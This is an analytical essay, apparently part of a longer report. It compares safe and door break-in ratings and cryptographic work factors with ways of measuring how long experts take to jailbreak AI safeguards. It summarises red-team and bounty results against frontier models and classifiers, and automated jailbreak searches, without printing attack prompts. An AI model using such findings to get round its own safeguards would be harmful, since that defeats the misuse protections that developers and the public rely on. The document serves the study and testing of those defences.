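BRE Global's *Loss Prevention Standard LPS 1175* (2020) rates doors, shutters, fences and security cabinets with a letter and a number. The letter, from A to H, specifies the tool kit and the number of attackers. Category A is one person with up to 2.5 kg of easily concealed tools, while category H is two people with up to 25 kg each, including oxyacetylene cutters and chainsaws for concrete. The number is the delay in minutes: 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20. The 2020 text is Issue 8.1, and Secured by Design, a British police scheme for security products, now accepts Issue 8.2 as the latest revision.

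Before Issue 8, the standard had a single scale from 1 to 8, and ratings for resisting better tools mostly also required longer delays. Rating 1 corresponded to today's A1 and rating 4 to D10. A buyer who expected professional burglars but had guards three minutes away could not specify what is now F3. The two-part scale allows 48 combinations, though BRE Global expects few buyers to need a single product that meets the most demanding ones. It suggests that buyers who want ten minutes' delay are more likely to use two F5 barriers in a row than one F10 barrier.

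BRE Global measures both working time, which excludes rests, tool changes and inspections, and total time, which includes them. For a ten-minute rating, testers get up to ten minutes of working time within a total of 30 minutes. For a one-minute rating, they get up to one minute within a total of ten. A breach is again defined physically. If the product is meant to keep people out, testers must pass an elliptical block measuring 400 mm by 225 mm through it.

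A test ends when the working time passes the target, so a successful rating gives only a lower bound on resistance. A D10 door has withstood ten minutes of attack, but it might have withstood eleven or sixty. BRE Global also tries to ensure that every unit sold would resist for at least as long as the units tested. It selects the sizes likely to be weakest, installs them using the weakest method in the instructions and disables optional features that would add resistance. The testers then look for the attack that takes the least working time.

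None of these ratings means that a product is unbreakable. They also can't be compared directly, because they count holes of different sizes as breaches. The hole that makes a safe fail UL 687 is about a third the area of CEN's smaller round block and a twenty-fifth the area of its larger one.

### What the minutes are for

A barrier that delays an attacker for 15 minutes is of little use unless someone detects the attack and responds within that time. ESSA explains that time ratings assume an alarm, and that customers choose a product according to how long the response will take. IFSEC Global, a security trade publication, similarly describes Issue 8 of LPS 1175 as a way to match the level of protection to the likely tools and the response time at a particular site. CEN's standard also assumes an alarm, and requires safes of grade III and above to have a cable hole, or provision for one,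 so that the owner can connect it.

The European tool coefficients also assume that someone may be around to hear an attack. A safe gets more units if breaking into it takes a noisy tool, because someone might hear it, but the noise gives no protection in an empty building with no alarm. The rating covers only the safe, so the owner has to provide the rest of the security.

Owners and insurers can then decide how much resistance they need. The Malaysian edition of the European standard includes a table of British insurance values by grade, and notes that international banks generally require grade V. The laboratory measures only resistance, so it doesn't need the probability of a burglary. Anthropic considered it impossible to ground that kind of figure in statistics for AI-assisted attacks.

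### Certified locks that opened in seconds

In August 2025, two security researchers showed that they could open UL-certified high-security electronic locks in seconds (Omo and Rowley, *Cash, Drugs, and Guns*, 2025). The locks, made by Securam, protect safes from eight brands. The digital secrets needed to open them were in the keypad on the outside of the safe, not in the lock inside (Grunwald, *Safe locks from SecuRam*). A second method misused a feature intended for locksmiths. Omo considered it more dangerous because it needed no special hardware and seemed to work on "almost any Securam Prologic lock in the world" (quoted in Schneier, *Hacking Electronic Safes*).

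Omo and Rowley say they told Securam, the lock's maker, about both methods in spring 2024, then kept them secret for more than a year because of the company's legal threats. Securam told Greenberg that it had no plans to update the lock's code (*We digitally cracked a high security safe*).

A related weakness is that some safe locks have reset codes that the manufacturer can use. 404 Media's *Massively Popular Safe Locks Have Secret Backdoor Codes* reported a letter in which Senator Ron Wyden criticised two of the largest makers for this. Wyden found that the Defense Department had barred such locks from government use but had deliberately kept the information from the public, so private owners went on relying on locks that the government had rejected.

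A safe's rating might not reveal either weakness. EN 1143-1 forbids non-destructive picking or manipulation of the lock during testing and leaves the lock's quality to a separate standard. LPS 1175 covers electrical manipulation only as far as the listed tools allow, and BRE Global recommends separate approval for electronic parts. A safe could therefore earn a high grade for its steel while having a lock that opens in seconds. In 2010, WIRED's *Gross insecurity of high tech locks exposed* quoted the lock expert Marc Weber Tobias as saying that standards "don't test for many real-world lock-cracking techniques" and that some top-grade locks opened in 30 seconds or less.

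Standards bodies respond to new attack methods mostly by publishing new editions. CEN's 2019 edition added a test with newer tools, called T2, and a safe that passes it gets an extra mark beside its grade. BRE Global added an optional plus sign for locks that resist manipulation. Both marks are useful to buyers who know to look for them. But the marks are optional, so a product without one can still carry an ordinary rating, which has no expiry date to prompt a new test. BRE Global's certification contract does more for existing products because it includes periodic audits and an agreement to fix faults.

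### The conditions a time rating needs

A break-in time of 15 minutes is a measurement only if the reader knows who was attacking, what they used, and when the clock was running. Together, the physical standards specify eight test conditions, each of which has a counterpart for AI safeguards.

| Condition | In the physical standards | For an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One or two trained people who have seen the drawings | The testers' number and skill, and what they know about the safeguards |
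| Tools | A list with limits on weight and power | Accounts, number of requests, computing budget and help from other AI models |
| Clock | Time with a tool on the target, sometimes with a cap on total time | Which hours count, and whether waiting after a ban is one of them |
| Breach | A test block passes through, or the door opens | The success threshold, the pass mark and the set of requests |
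| State of the target | The weakest size, fitting and locking that the maker allows | The weakest version on sale, including on partner platforms |
| Result that counts | The lowest from several attacks | The fastest breach, with the number of attempts stated |
| Exclusions | For example lock manipulation, vehicles or tunnelling | For example stolen access keys or theft of the model's weights |
| Edition | The issue of the standard and the design tested | The versions of the model and classifier, and the date |

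The rule that the lowest result counts needs the most care when applied to AI safeguards. A laboratory makes only a few attacks on a safe, and a steel wall of a given thickness takes a fairly predictable time to cut, whereas finding a jailbreak depends much more on luck and insight. The fastest of 20 teams will usually beat the fastest of two against the same safeguard, so a developer could improve its result by hiring fewer testers. A standard that counts the lowest result would therefore also have to fix the number of attempts.

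### Where the comparison fails

A burglar who needs 15 minutes to cut open a TL-15 safe has to repeat that work on each additional TL-15 safe, and risks arrest each time. In contrast, once a jailbreak is public, others can copy it without repeating the work of finding it.

The place of attack matters too. Cutting steel is noisy and happens where the owner can send a guard. Someone looking for a jailbreak can work from another country, stop for a week and start again with a new account. A safe that resists attack for 15 minutes may be good enough if guards arrive in ten. An AI safeguard that takes 15 hours to break could still be inadequate if nobody responds to the failed attempts, because the attacker can spread those hours over a month.

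Attackers can practise privately on both safes and AI safeguards. A burglar can buy the same model of safe and practise on it at home, which is one reason to give testers the drawings. Someone attacking an AI safeguard can practise on an AI model with downloadable weights, but must still find out whether the method works on the real target. If the target runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor those attempts, whereas a safe maker cannot see attacks on its products. The developer can also repair a classifier for everyone at once, while a flaw in a safe lock may require a visit to each owner.

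The Securam case is a closer parallel to a jailbreak than any attack with a drill. Two people did the difficult work once, and their method then applied to almost every lock of the same type. A burglar would still have to reach each safe, but could open it without the minutes of cutting on which its rating is based. For AI safeguards, testers can reuse the conditions of a physical rating but not its pass marks. They need one figure for discovering a bypass and another for using a bypass that somebody else has discovered.

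## Time to breach for AI safeguards

Time to breach is the working time a specified attacker needs to find a reliable jailbreak rather than copy a published one. People who test physical safes record conditions such as the attacker, the tools and how time is counted, but these are harder to define for an AI model.

### Setting the clock

An expert who broke a company's previous model brings methods that may have taken weeks to develop, and those weeks don't count towards the new result. OpenAI deliberately chooses experienced testers. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they don't start from scratch with each model, and many of them build up attack techniques over time. Their experience helps OpenAI find weaknesses, but it makes the measured time depend on the testers' past work as well as on the safeguard.

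Time to breach also depends on how much access testers have. An ordinary user sees only an answer, a refusal or a block. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations, and the label that the classifiers gave each attempt. In earlier biosecurity tests, OpenAI also gave the institute model versions without certain guardrails, and switched off selected safeguards so that testers could probe the others separately. This access should help testers find a jailbreak sooner than an equally skilled criminal would.

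The hours a tester works can also differ from the computing time an attack uses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's red team used a custom algorithm to send one AI system thousands of automated prompts, until the system gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. A program like this can run overnight unattended, so testers should record both their working hours and the computing their programs use.

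The time to breach depends on what counts as a breach. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported. The safeguards had therefore been breached soon after launch by the hacker's definition, but not yet by Anthropic's.

### The UK institute's times

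The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives breach times for two unnamed systems. More recent figures come from the system cards that developers publish with new models, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

| System | Domain | Expert time | What the jailbreak achieved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | A high rate of harmful answers, using a weakness that was already public | UK AI Security Institute |
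| Unnamed system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | A similar rate, using a new jailbreak | UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyber | 6 hours | Violating answers to every malicious query OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Cyber | A few hours | Answers to single questions | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Cyber | About two more days | Some steps of longer agent tasks, but not reliably whole tasks | Anthropic |
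| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Cyber | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, some of which completed long agent tasks | OpenAI |

The UK government presented the first two times as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But the institute also found that recent models from different companies took very different amounts of expert time to break. Unless the two unnamed systems came from the same company, the gap could partly reflect a difference between companies. The first test was also easier because the tester found and applied a known weakness instead of inventing a jailbreak. Ten minutes is still a fair measure of how weak that system was, because a real attacker would have used the known weakness too.

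The times also apply to only one kind of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the UK AI Security Institute's red team, compared five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute found the same pattern within a single model. This happens because developers build some safeguards only for particular dangers. A developer that published a single breach time for a whole model could choose the time for its best-defended domain.

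The similar results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 don't show whether OpenAI's safeguards got stronger between April and July. The institute had deep access to GPT-5.6's safeguards, but OpenAI did not specify what access the institute had to GPT-5.5's. The six hours also apply to a version that OpenAI later changed, and the institute could not check the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported before launch, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

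Anthropic came closest to publishing a forecast. It expected Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Whether they did depends on what counts as a breach. The institute got past the safeguards on single questions within hours, but after two more days it had no reliable jailbreak for long agent tasks and was still modifying its attack. It warned that these times don't measure Fable 5's relative robustness, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

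Other testers spent days on these safeguards, mostly testing a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar protection. Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to the launch version, and could then use the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Its jailbreaks for other tasks were also narrow. A second company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware and failed.

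Four private organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They received feedback on which safeguard had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits, and it added protections against them. OpenAI didn't report how many hours the four organisations spent, so their result can't be used to set even a minimum time to breach. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against those attacks, but refusal rates don't measure how long an expert would need to invent a new jailbreak.

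### Thousands of hours from crowds

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 involved far more hours. In January, the company reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They were trying to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody did. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

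In February, Anthropic invited the public to attack a more practical version for a week, in a challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Four people completed the challenge, one of whom found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic described a later version of the classifiers in January 2026. The earlier system checked answers separately from questions, so it could miss harmful answers that looked harmless on their own. The new one reads both together. A first check, which takes little compute, uses the model's internal activity to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The new system uses much less compute than the earlier one and refuses far fewer harmless requests. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

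A month later, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier time-to-breach figures, measured in hours of mostly human effort, had given little indication of how those systems would do against it.

The public bounty on Fable 5's cyber safeguards had a similar outcome to the earlier tests. By June 5, 2026, participants had made about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same protection, which Anthropic estimated took roughly 1,000 hours of effort. They found two jailbreaks for single tasks but no universal one. However, unlike real attackers, they couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

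### Why a single number misleads

The 3,000 hours are a total for 183 people, who spent about 16 hours each on average and all failed to find a universal jailbreak. Comparing that total with the institute's seven hours therefore doesn't show that the safeguard is hundreds of times stronger. The 183 people also varied in skill, and some probably gave up early.

Adding up hours treats each hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak. If that were true, 1,000 hours without a breach would show with 95% confidence that the average time to breach exceeds about 330 hours. But suppose each attacker needs ten hours just to learn how a particular safeguard behaves. A thousand people could then attack it for an hour each without finding anything, while ten people spending 100 hours each, the same total, might all succeed.

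The institute's figures, ten minutes and seven hours, are each a single time, so luck plays a large part. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour. Even if two systems were equally strong, one would take at least 42 times as long as the other, the ratio of seven hours to ten minutes, in about one pair of tests in 21. By the same calculation, the true ratio between the institute's two systems could be anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. The tester had to invent a new jailbreak for the second system, which is further evidence that it was stronger, but two tests cannot support a figure nearly as precise as "40-fold".

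Times to breach are also likely to be skewed. If testers had a constant chance of success each hour and took 20 hours on average, half would succeed within 14 hours and a tenth within about two, while another tenth would need more than 46. Reporting only the average therefore obscures the fast attackers, who matter most if they publish what they find.

The results of testers who never succeed are censored. Leaving them out, or treating each tester's last hour as a breach, makes the safeguard look weaker than it is. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. The reassurance such a statement provides depends on how many people searched and how long each of them searched.

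### A curve of breaches against effort

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with methods called survival analysis. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to jailbreaks. It used an automated system in which AI models play a malicious user and try to get an AI agent with tools to carry out a harmful task. The tasks covered 44 harmful behaviours, each worded in four ways. For each prompt, the system tried up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each and stopped at the first success.

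Their clock counts strategies instead of hours. If S is the number of the first strategy that works, the discovery curve gives the chance of a jailbreak by strategy s:

Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s)

A steep curve means that attackers find jailbreaks quickly. To summarise it in one number, Talokar and colleagues add up its values, here over ten strategies:

Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

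A model that always fails on the first strategy scores 10, and one that never fails scores 0. Suppose attackers eventually jailbreak models A and B on 80% of prompts each, so both have the same ordinary attack success rate. A scores 7.2 if all the successes against it come on the second strategy, while B scores 1.6 if all those against it come on the ninth.

The score still depends on the attacker. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as the target and a limit of five strategies, the new attack system scored 67.8 on a measure of how fully the agent carried out the harmful tasks. An older attack system designed for chatbots scored 27.0, even though both used Qwen3-Next to run the attacks. A safeguard's curve therefore needs a label with the attacker class.

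### Five testers, two of whom never succeed

The same methods work when the testers are human and time is measured in hours. Suppose that a developer hires five experts of similar skill, gives them the same access and allows each up to 40 hours. They work separately and don't share their findings. Three of them find a jailbreak that meets the threshold, after 4, 10 and 30 hours. A fourth has to leave for another job after 16 hours without success, and the fifth reaches the 40-hour limit without finding one.

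Simple ways of summarizing the time to breach give different results. The three testers who succeeded took 15 hours on average. Counting the other two as if they had succeeded when they stopped raises the average to 20 hours, and dividing the total of 100 hours by the three breaches gives 33 hours per breach.

The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to draw a survival curve, uses the censored results without guessing when those testers would have succeeded. For each time a breach occurs, it calculates the share of testers still working who did not succeed at that moment. It then multiplies these shares together.

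| Hours worked | Testers still at work | Share not succeeding | Chance of no breach so far | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4/5 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 4 | 3/4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% | 40% |
| 30 | 2 | 1/2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% | 70% |

The tester who left counts as still working at 4 and 10 hours but not at 30, so the estimated chance of a breach within 40 hours is 70%, even though only three of the five testers (60%) succeeded. The median time to breach is 30 hours, when the chance of no breach first falls below half.

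Nobody can calculate an ordinary average from these results, because the fifth tester might have needed 41 hours or 4,000. A restricted mean avoids the problem by counting only the first 40 hours. It is the area under the curve that shows the chance of no breach:

(4 × 1) + (6 × 0.8) + (20 × 0.6) + (10 × 0.3) = 23.8 hours

On average, testers like these would work 23.8 of the first 40 hours without a jailbreak. The other 16.2 hours are the area under the breach curve, which corresponds to the score Talokar and colleagues use.

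With five testers, these figures are very uncertain. A standard 95% interval for the 70% chance of a breach runs from 28% to 99%, and the interval for the restricted mean runs from about 11 to 37 hours. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one expert in five could breach its safeguard within 40 hours, a developer would need 14 experts to try for the full 40 hours and all fail.

The method also assumes that testers who stop early would have been as likely to succeed as those who continue. That holds if a tester leaves for another job, but not if testers leave because they are stuck. Anthropic faced this problem in its private bounty on Fable 5, where 2,000 submissions produced no successful jailbreak. It continued the work as a project paid by the hour, partly to keep participants engaged. Hourly pay is better than a prize for measuring time to breach because it gives stuck testers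 a reason to continue and requires someone to record their hours.

A curve, unlike a single time, can also be used to estimate how likely it is that at least one of many attackers succeeds early. In the example, one tester has a 20% chance of success within four hours. If 20 equally skilled attackers worked independently, the chance that all of them would fail in that time is 0.8^20, or about 1%. When any one attacker might publish a jailbreak for everyone else, the first few hours of the curve matter more than the median.

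### Comparing two safeguards

Survival analysis also offers a way to compare safeguards. The hazard is the chance that an attacker who has failed so far will succeed in the next hour or with the next strategy. A hazard ratio compares this chance between two conditions. Talokar and colleagues used hazard ratios to compare attacks in different languages within the same harmful task, so that differences in task difficulty wouldn't distort the result. A safeguard tester could compare the old and new versions of a classifier in the same way.

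Suppose the new version has a hazard ratio of 0.5, meaning that at every stage a tester who has not yet broken through is half as likely to do so as with the old version. If the old version had a 30% chance of no breach within 40 hours, the new version's chance is the square root of 0.3, or about 55%. The chance of a breach falls from 70% to about 45%.

A single ratio is a good summary only if it stays roughly constant over time. Closing one obvious gap may stop the quick breaches without slowing patient attackers. The two curves would then differ early on and later fall at the same rate, so the tester should publish the curves themselves.

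Small differences take a lot of testing to detect. By a standard formula, a comparison between equal groups needs about 65 breaches in total for an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.5, which means that breaches occur at half the rate in one group. Developers are unlikely to hire enough experts to produce 65 separate breaches, but automated attackers can repeat a test hundreds of times. Anthropic used an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns on each short hacking task and backtrack when a safeguard blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. If Anthropic also recorded the turn of each success, it could plot a time-to-breach curve for each model.

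### Expert hours and criminal hours

The main objection to all these measurements is that nobody knows how to estimate a criminal's time to breach from an expert's, and no fixed multiplier could account for all the differences between them. The UK AI Security Institute expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar jailbreak. Criminals also lack the inside information that testers get, and a developer may ban them halfway through. But they can spread their attempts over months, and when many of them try, there are more chances for one to succeed by luck.

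Automation makes the conversion even harder. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would take a single chip about 80 years. With the best jailbreak it found, the model completed 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. For Astra, OpenAI counted 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its search, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also noted that its newer attack methods achieve more with the same computing, so GPU-hour counts become less meaningful over time, as counts of expert hours do.

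Relative breach times are still useful for comparing systems side by side. If the same team, with the same access and the same definition of a breach, takes ten minutes to break one system and seven hours to break another, the second is probably harder for criminals to break too, even if neither time predicts how long they would need. Published times are a weak basis for comparison because the institute's access, domains and tasks changed from one test to the next.

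The ranking of systems by time to breach can change with the attacker. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, nearly always got past Anthropic's deployed biology classifier. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days applying the same technique to Fable 5's cyber safeguards and got some answers to single questions but found no universal jailbreak. The domains and testers differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that automation may shorten the time to breach much more for some safeguards than for others. Testers should therefore rank systems separately for manual and automated attacks.

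A ranking also can't establish that a safeguard is "difficult" to circumvent, since all the ranked systems could be weak. A ranking is better suited to checking Anthropic's plan to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the initial Constitutional Classifiers, because that plan makes a comparison. Anthropic could hire experts who have attacked neither version, randomly assign each of them to the old or the new one, and publish both curves. Experts who attacked both would apply what they learned from the first to the second, making the second look weaker than it is.

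## Work factors in cryptography

Cryptographers measure a system's strength by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. This measure is absolute, so they don't have to rely on rankings. They usually state it in bits. A system has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2^128 operations, where an operation is a small fixed computation such as testing a key.

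Attackers can do little better against a well-designed cipher than try every key. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. On average, an attacker would find the right key after trying half of them, but a factor of two makes little difference at this scale.

Some systems need much longer keys because attackers have easier methods than trying every key. RSA, for example, can be broken by factoring a large number, which is difficult but takes less work than trying every key of that length. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) compares the advice of several official bodies and research groups. One of them, the European network ECRYPT, matches 128-bit security with 3,072-bit keys for RSA and 256-bit keys for elliptic curves, another widely used family.

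### From bits to dollars

To convert a work factor into time and money, someone has to know what an operation costs. In 2020, Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, priced an attack on SHA-1, a standard function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. The attack takes about 2^61.6 SHA-1 computations on a gaming graphics card. One card would need 27 years, which at a rent of $35 a month comes to about $11,000. If testing a key costs about as much as one of these computations, a search through all 128-bit keys would cost:

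$11,000 × 2^(128 − 61.6) ≈ $11,000 × 9.7 × 10^19 ≈ $10^24

The search would cost roughly ten billion times the world's yearly economic output. A billion of the cards working together would take 2.6 trillion years to finish it. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of the search would take about a century to fall to a billion dollars.

One more key bit doubles the attacker's cost to $2 × 10^24, while the user only has to store that extra bit. In practice, ciphers offer a few fixed key lengths. AES, the most widely used cipher for two parties who share a key, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore requires about 40% more computation from the user and makes a key search 2^128 times longer.

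### Conditions behind the number

A work factor depends on what the attacker can do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every ten seconds would need 53 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million a second would need less than half a second.

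Cryptographers reduce this dependence by assuming that the attacker knows everything except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend the same assumption for computer security in general. Many people can look for flaws in a public design without endangering its users. The key is small, so it is easier to protect than a whole design, and it is easy to replace.

The attack must also be a defined computation, so that anyone can count its steps and recognise success. When a machine broke a coded message in a 1998 contest, the decrypted text read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys", so no judge was needed to confirm that the attack had worked. With a good cipher, a key with 127 of its 128 bits correct produces gibberish, just as any other wrong key does, so an attacker can't tell that it was close.

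These conditions make it possible to calculate how much work a known attack takes. They don't rule out a better attack that nobody has found, and almost no system in use has been proven safe from one. (An exception is the one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it.) Confidence in the figure comes from skilled people having tried for years to find a better attack and failed.

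### How work factors fall

A system can become weak without any advance in mathematics, because computing gets cheaper. DES, a US government standard from 1977, had 56-bit keys. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 88 billion DES keys a second. It won a contest to break a DES message in 56 hours, after testing about a quarter of the possible keys. A full search would have taken nine and a half days. US officials had claimed that reading one message would take months on multimillion-dollar computer networks. According to Rambus, most of the budget went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have been cheaper. Six months later, EFF (1999) announced that the machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers had broken another message in 22 hours and 15 minutes. At Leurent and Peyrin's price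 per operation, a full search would have cost about $230 by 2020.

Researchers broke SHA-1 mainly through better mathematics. SHA-1 gives each file a 160-bit fingerprint, and an attacker tries to find a collision, which is two different files with the same fingerprint. Anyone who signs one of the files has in effect signed the other. A method that works on any function with 160-bit fingerprints finds a collision after about 2^80 computations, and researchers steadily found methods for SHA-1 that needed fewer.

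| Attack | Computations for one collision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| General method | 2^80 | About $3.8 billion at the 2020 price |
| First theoretical attack, 2004 | 2^69 | Nobody carried it out |
| First actual collision, 2017 | 2^64.7 | About $110,000 |
| Leurent and Peyrin, 2020 | 2^61.2 | About $11,000 |

The 2017 cost comes from ComplexDiscovery's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger*. Between 2017 and 2020, the number of computations needed on the same type of card fell by a factor of 11, enough to account for the whole drop in price. Even for such a well-defined attack, Leurent and Peyrin underestimated the cost. They calculated that a more dangerous kind of collision would cost $45,000, but paid $75,000 because rents were higher and they lost some time preparing the attack.

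The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans for this decline by setting dates after which an algorithm may no longer protect new data. It deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and barred it from digital signatures at the end of 2013, more than three years before the first collision. The deadline protected only the people who acted on it, and many programs still accepted SHA-1 signatures in 2020.

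NIST also sets dates by security strength, and AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) reproduces the table. The costs below are for a full key search at the 2020 price.

| Security strength | NIST's rule for protecting new data | Cost of a key search |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | Disallowed | $3.8 billion |
| 112 bits | Acceptable through 2030, disallowed from 2031 | $1.6 × 10^19 |
| 128 bits | Acceptable after 2030 as well | $1.1 × 10^24 |

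NIST is therefore retiring 112-bit security while breaking it by brute force still costs far more than anyone could pay. The margin allows for data that must stay secret for decades and for attacks that nobody has found yet. NIST can also retire an algorithm sooner than its strength would require. According to *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, NIST listed triple DES at 112 bits but allowed its use for protecting new data only through 2023.

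### When the best known attack changes

In 2026, AI models began finding better attacks themselves. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. This reduced the work needed to break the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, and HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's process. The computing for the project cost around $100,000. As with jailbreaks, reusing the attack costs far less than discovering it. Anyone who knows the attack can run it in under four hours on a single 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

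The larger HAWK-512 had enough security margin that the attack on it remains impractical. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, reports that the attack cut its security from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, making it at least a million times easier to break. The same model also made an attack on seven of AES's ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster. That attack doesn't reach full AES and needs an impractical amount of data, so AES users don't have to change anything. AES had survived about 25 years of scrutiny, compared with HAWK's two.

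The next discoveries affected systems already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the US government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies said that the weaknesses "have always existed", so if Valsorda is right, the curves never had the 128 bits of security that experts had assigned to them.

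### What AI developers can borrow

Saltzer and Schroeder give eight design principles for secure computers, then discuss work factor separately, as an idea from physical security that applies "only imperfectly" to computer systems. Trying every possibility may be useless against a computer's protections, so an attacker instead waits for a hardware failure or searches for an implementation error. Saltzer and Schroeder say it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long either will take.

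Looking for a jailbreak is much closer to searching for a mistake than to trying keys. The number of possible prompts doesn't measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, because an unknown number of those prompts work and an attacker can learn from attempts that partly succeed. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible twenty-token prompts, which a developer could advertise as 332 bits of security, yet experts have found universal jailbreaks within hours.

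Cryptography is also vulnerable to indirect attacks. A 128-bit rating covers only the algorithm, and a product that uses the algorithm may have other weaknesses. Before finding the flaw in HAWK, Claude had found weaknesses in several major cryptographic libraries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) attributes those weaknesses to programmers' errors.

AI developers can still state the best known attack, as cryptographers do. A developer could publish the shortest time and the lowest cost at which anyone has breached the safeguard, with the date of each result, and show the method only to trusted testers. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they announced the cryptographic weaknesses they had discovered but withheld the methods. When rating a safeguard, developers should also assume that the attacker knows how it works. Otherwise the rating could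 become invalid when an employee leaves or somebody leaks a document.

The idea of a security margin also applies to AI safeguards, but they have much less of it. The 42-fold difference between the UK AI Security Institute's two unnamed systems is only 5.4 bits. Better mathematics alone made SHA-1 about 350,000 times easier to attack. If a safeguard that takes 1,000 hours to breach became easier to breach by the same factor, breaching it would take about ten seconds.

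A retirement date matters more when the margin is this small. A safeguard's rating could lapse on a fixed date unless testers repeat their work with current attacks, and lapse immediately if someone demonstrates a much better attack. NIST can plan years ahead, but AI developers would need shorter periods. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, appeared a month after Anthropic's January 2026 results.

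AI misuse safeguards lack cryptography's exponential gap between the user's work and the attacker's. An AI developer cannot double an attacker's work with a step as small as adding one binary digit to a key. More protection can place a heavy burden on the developer and its ordinary users, as Anthropic's prototype classifiers did, and nobody can calculate in advance how much longer it will delay an attacker.

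AI safeguards also have no equivalent of a cryptographic key, a small secret that its owner can replace in moments if it leaks, and that never opened anyone else's messages. A jailbreak is more like a flaw in the algorithm, because it can work from any account until the developer repairs the system. Replacing a flawed algorithm is slow even in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI are rushing to move their systems to new cryptographic standards, and expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

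### The hope for proof

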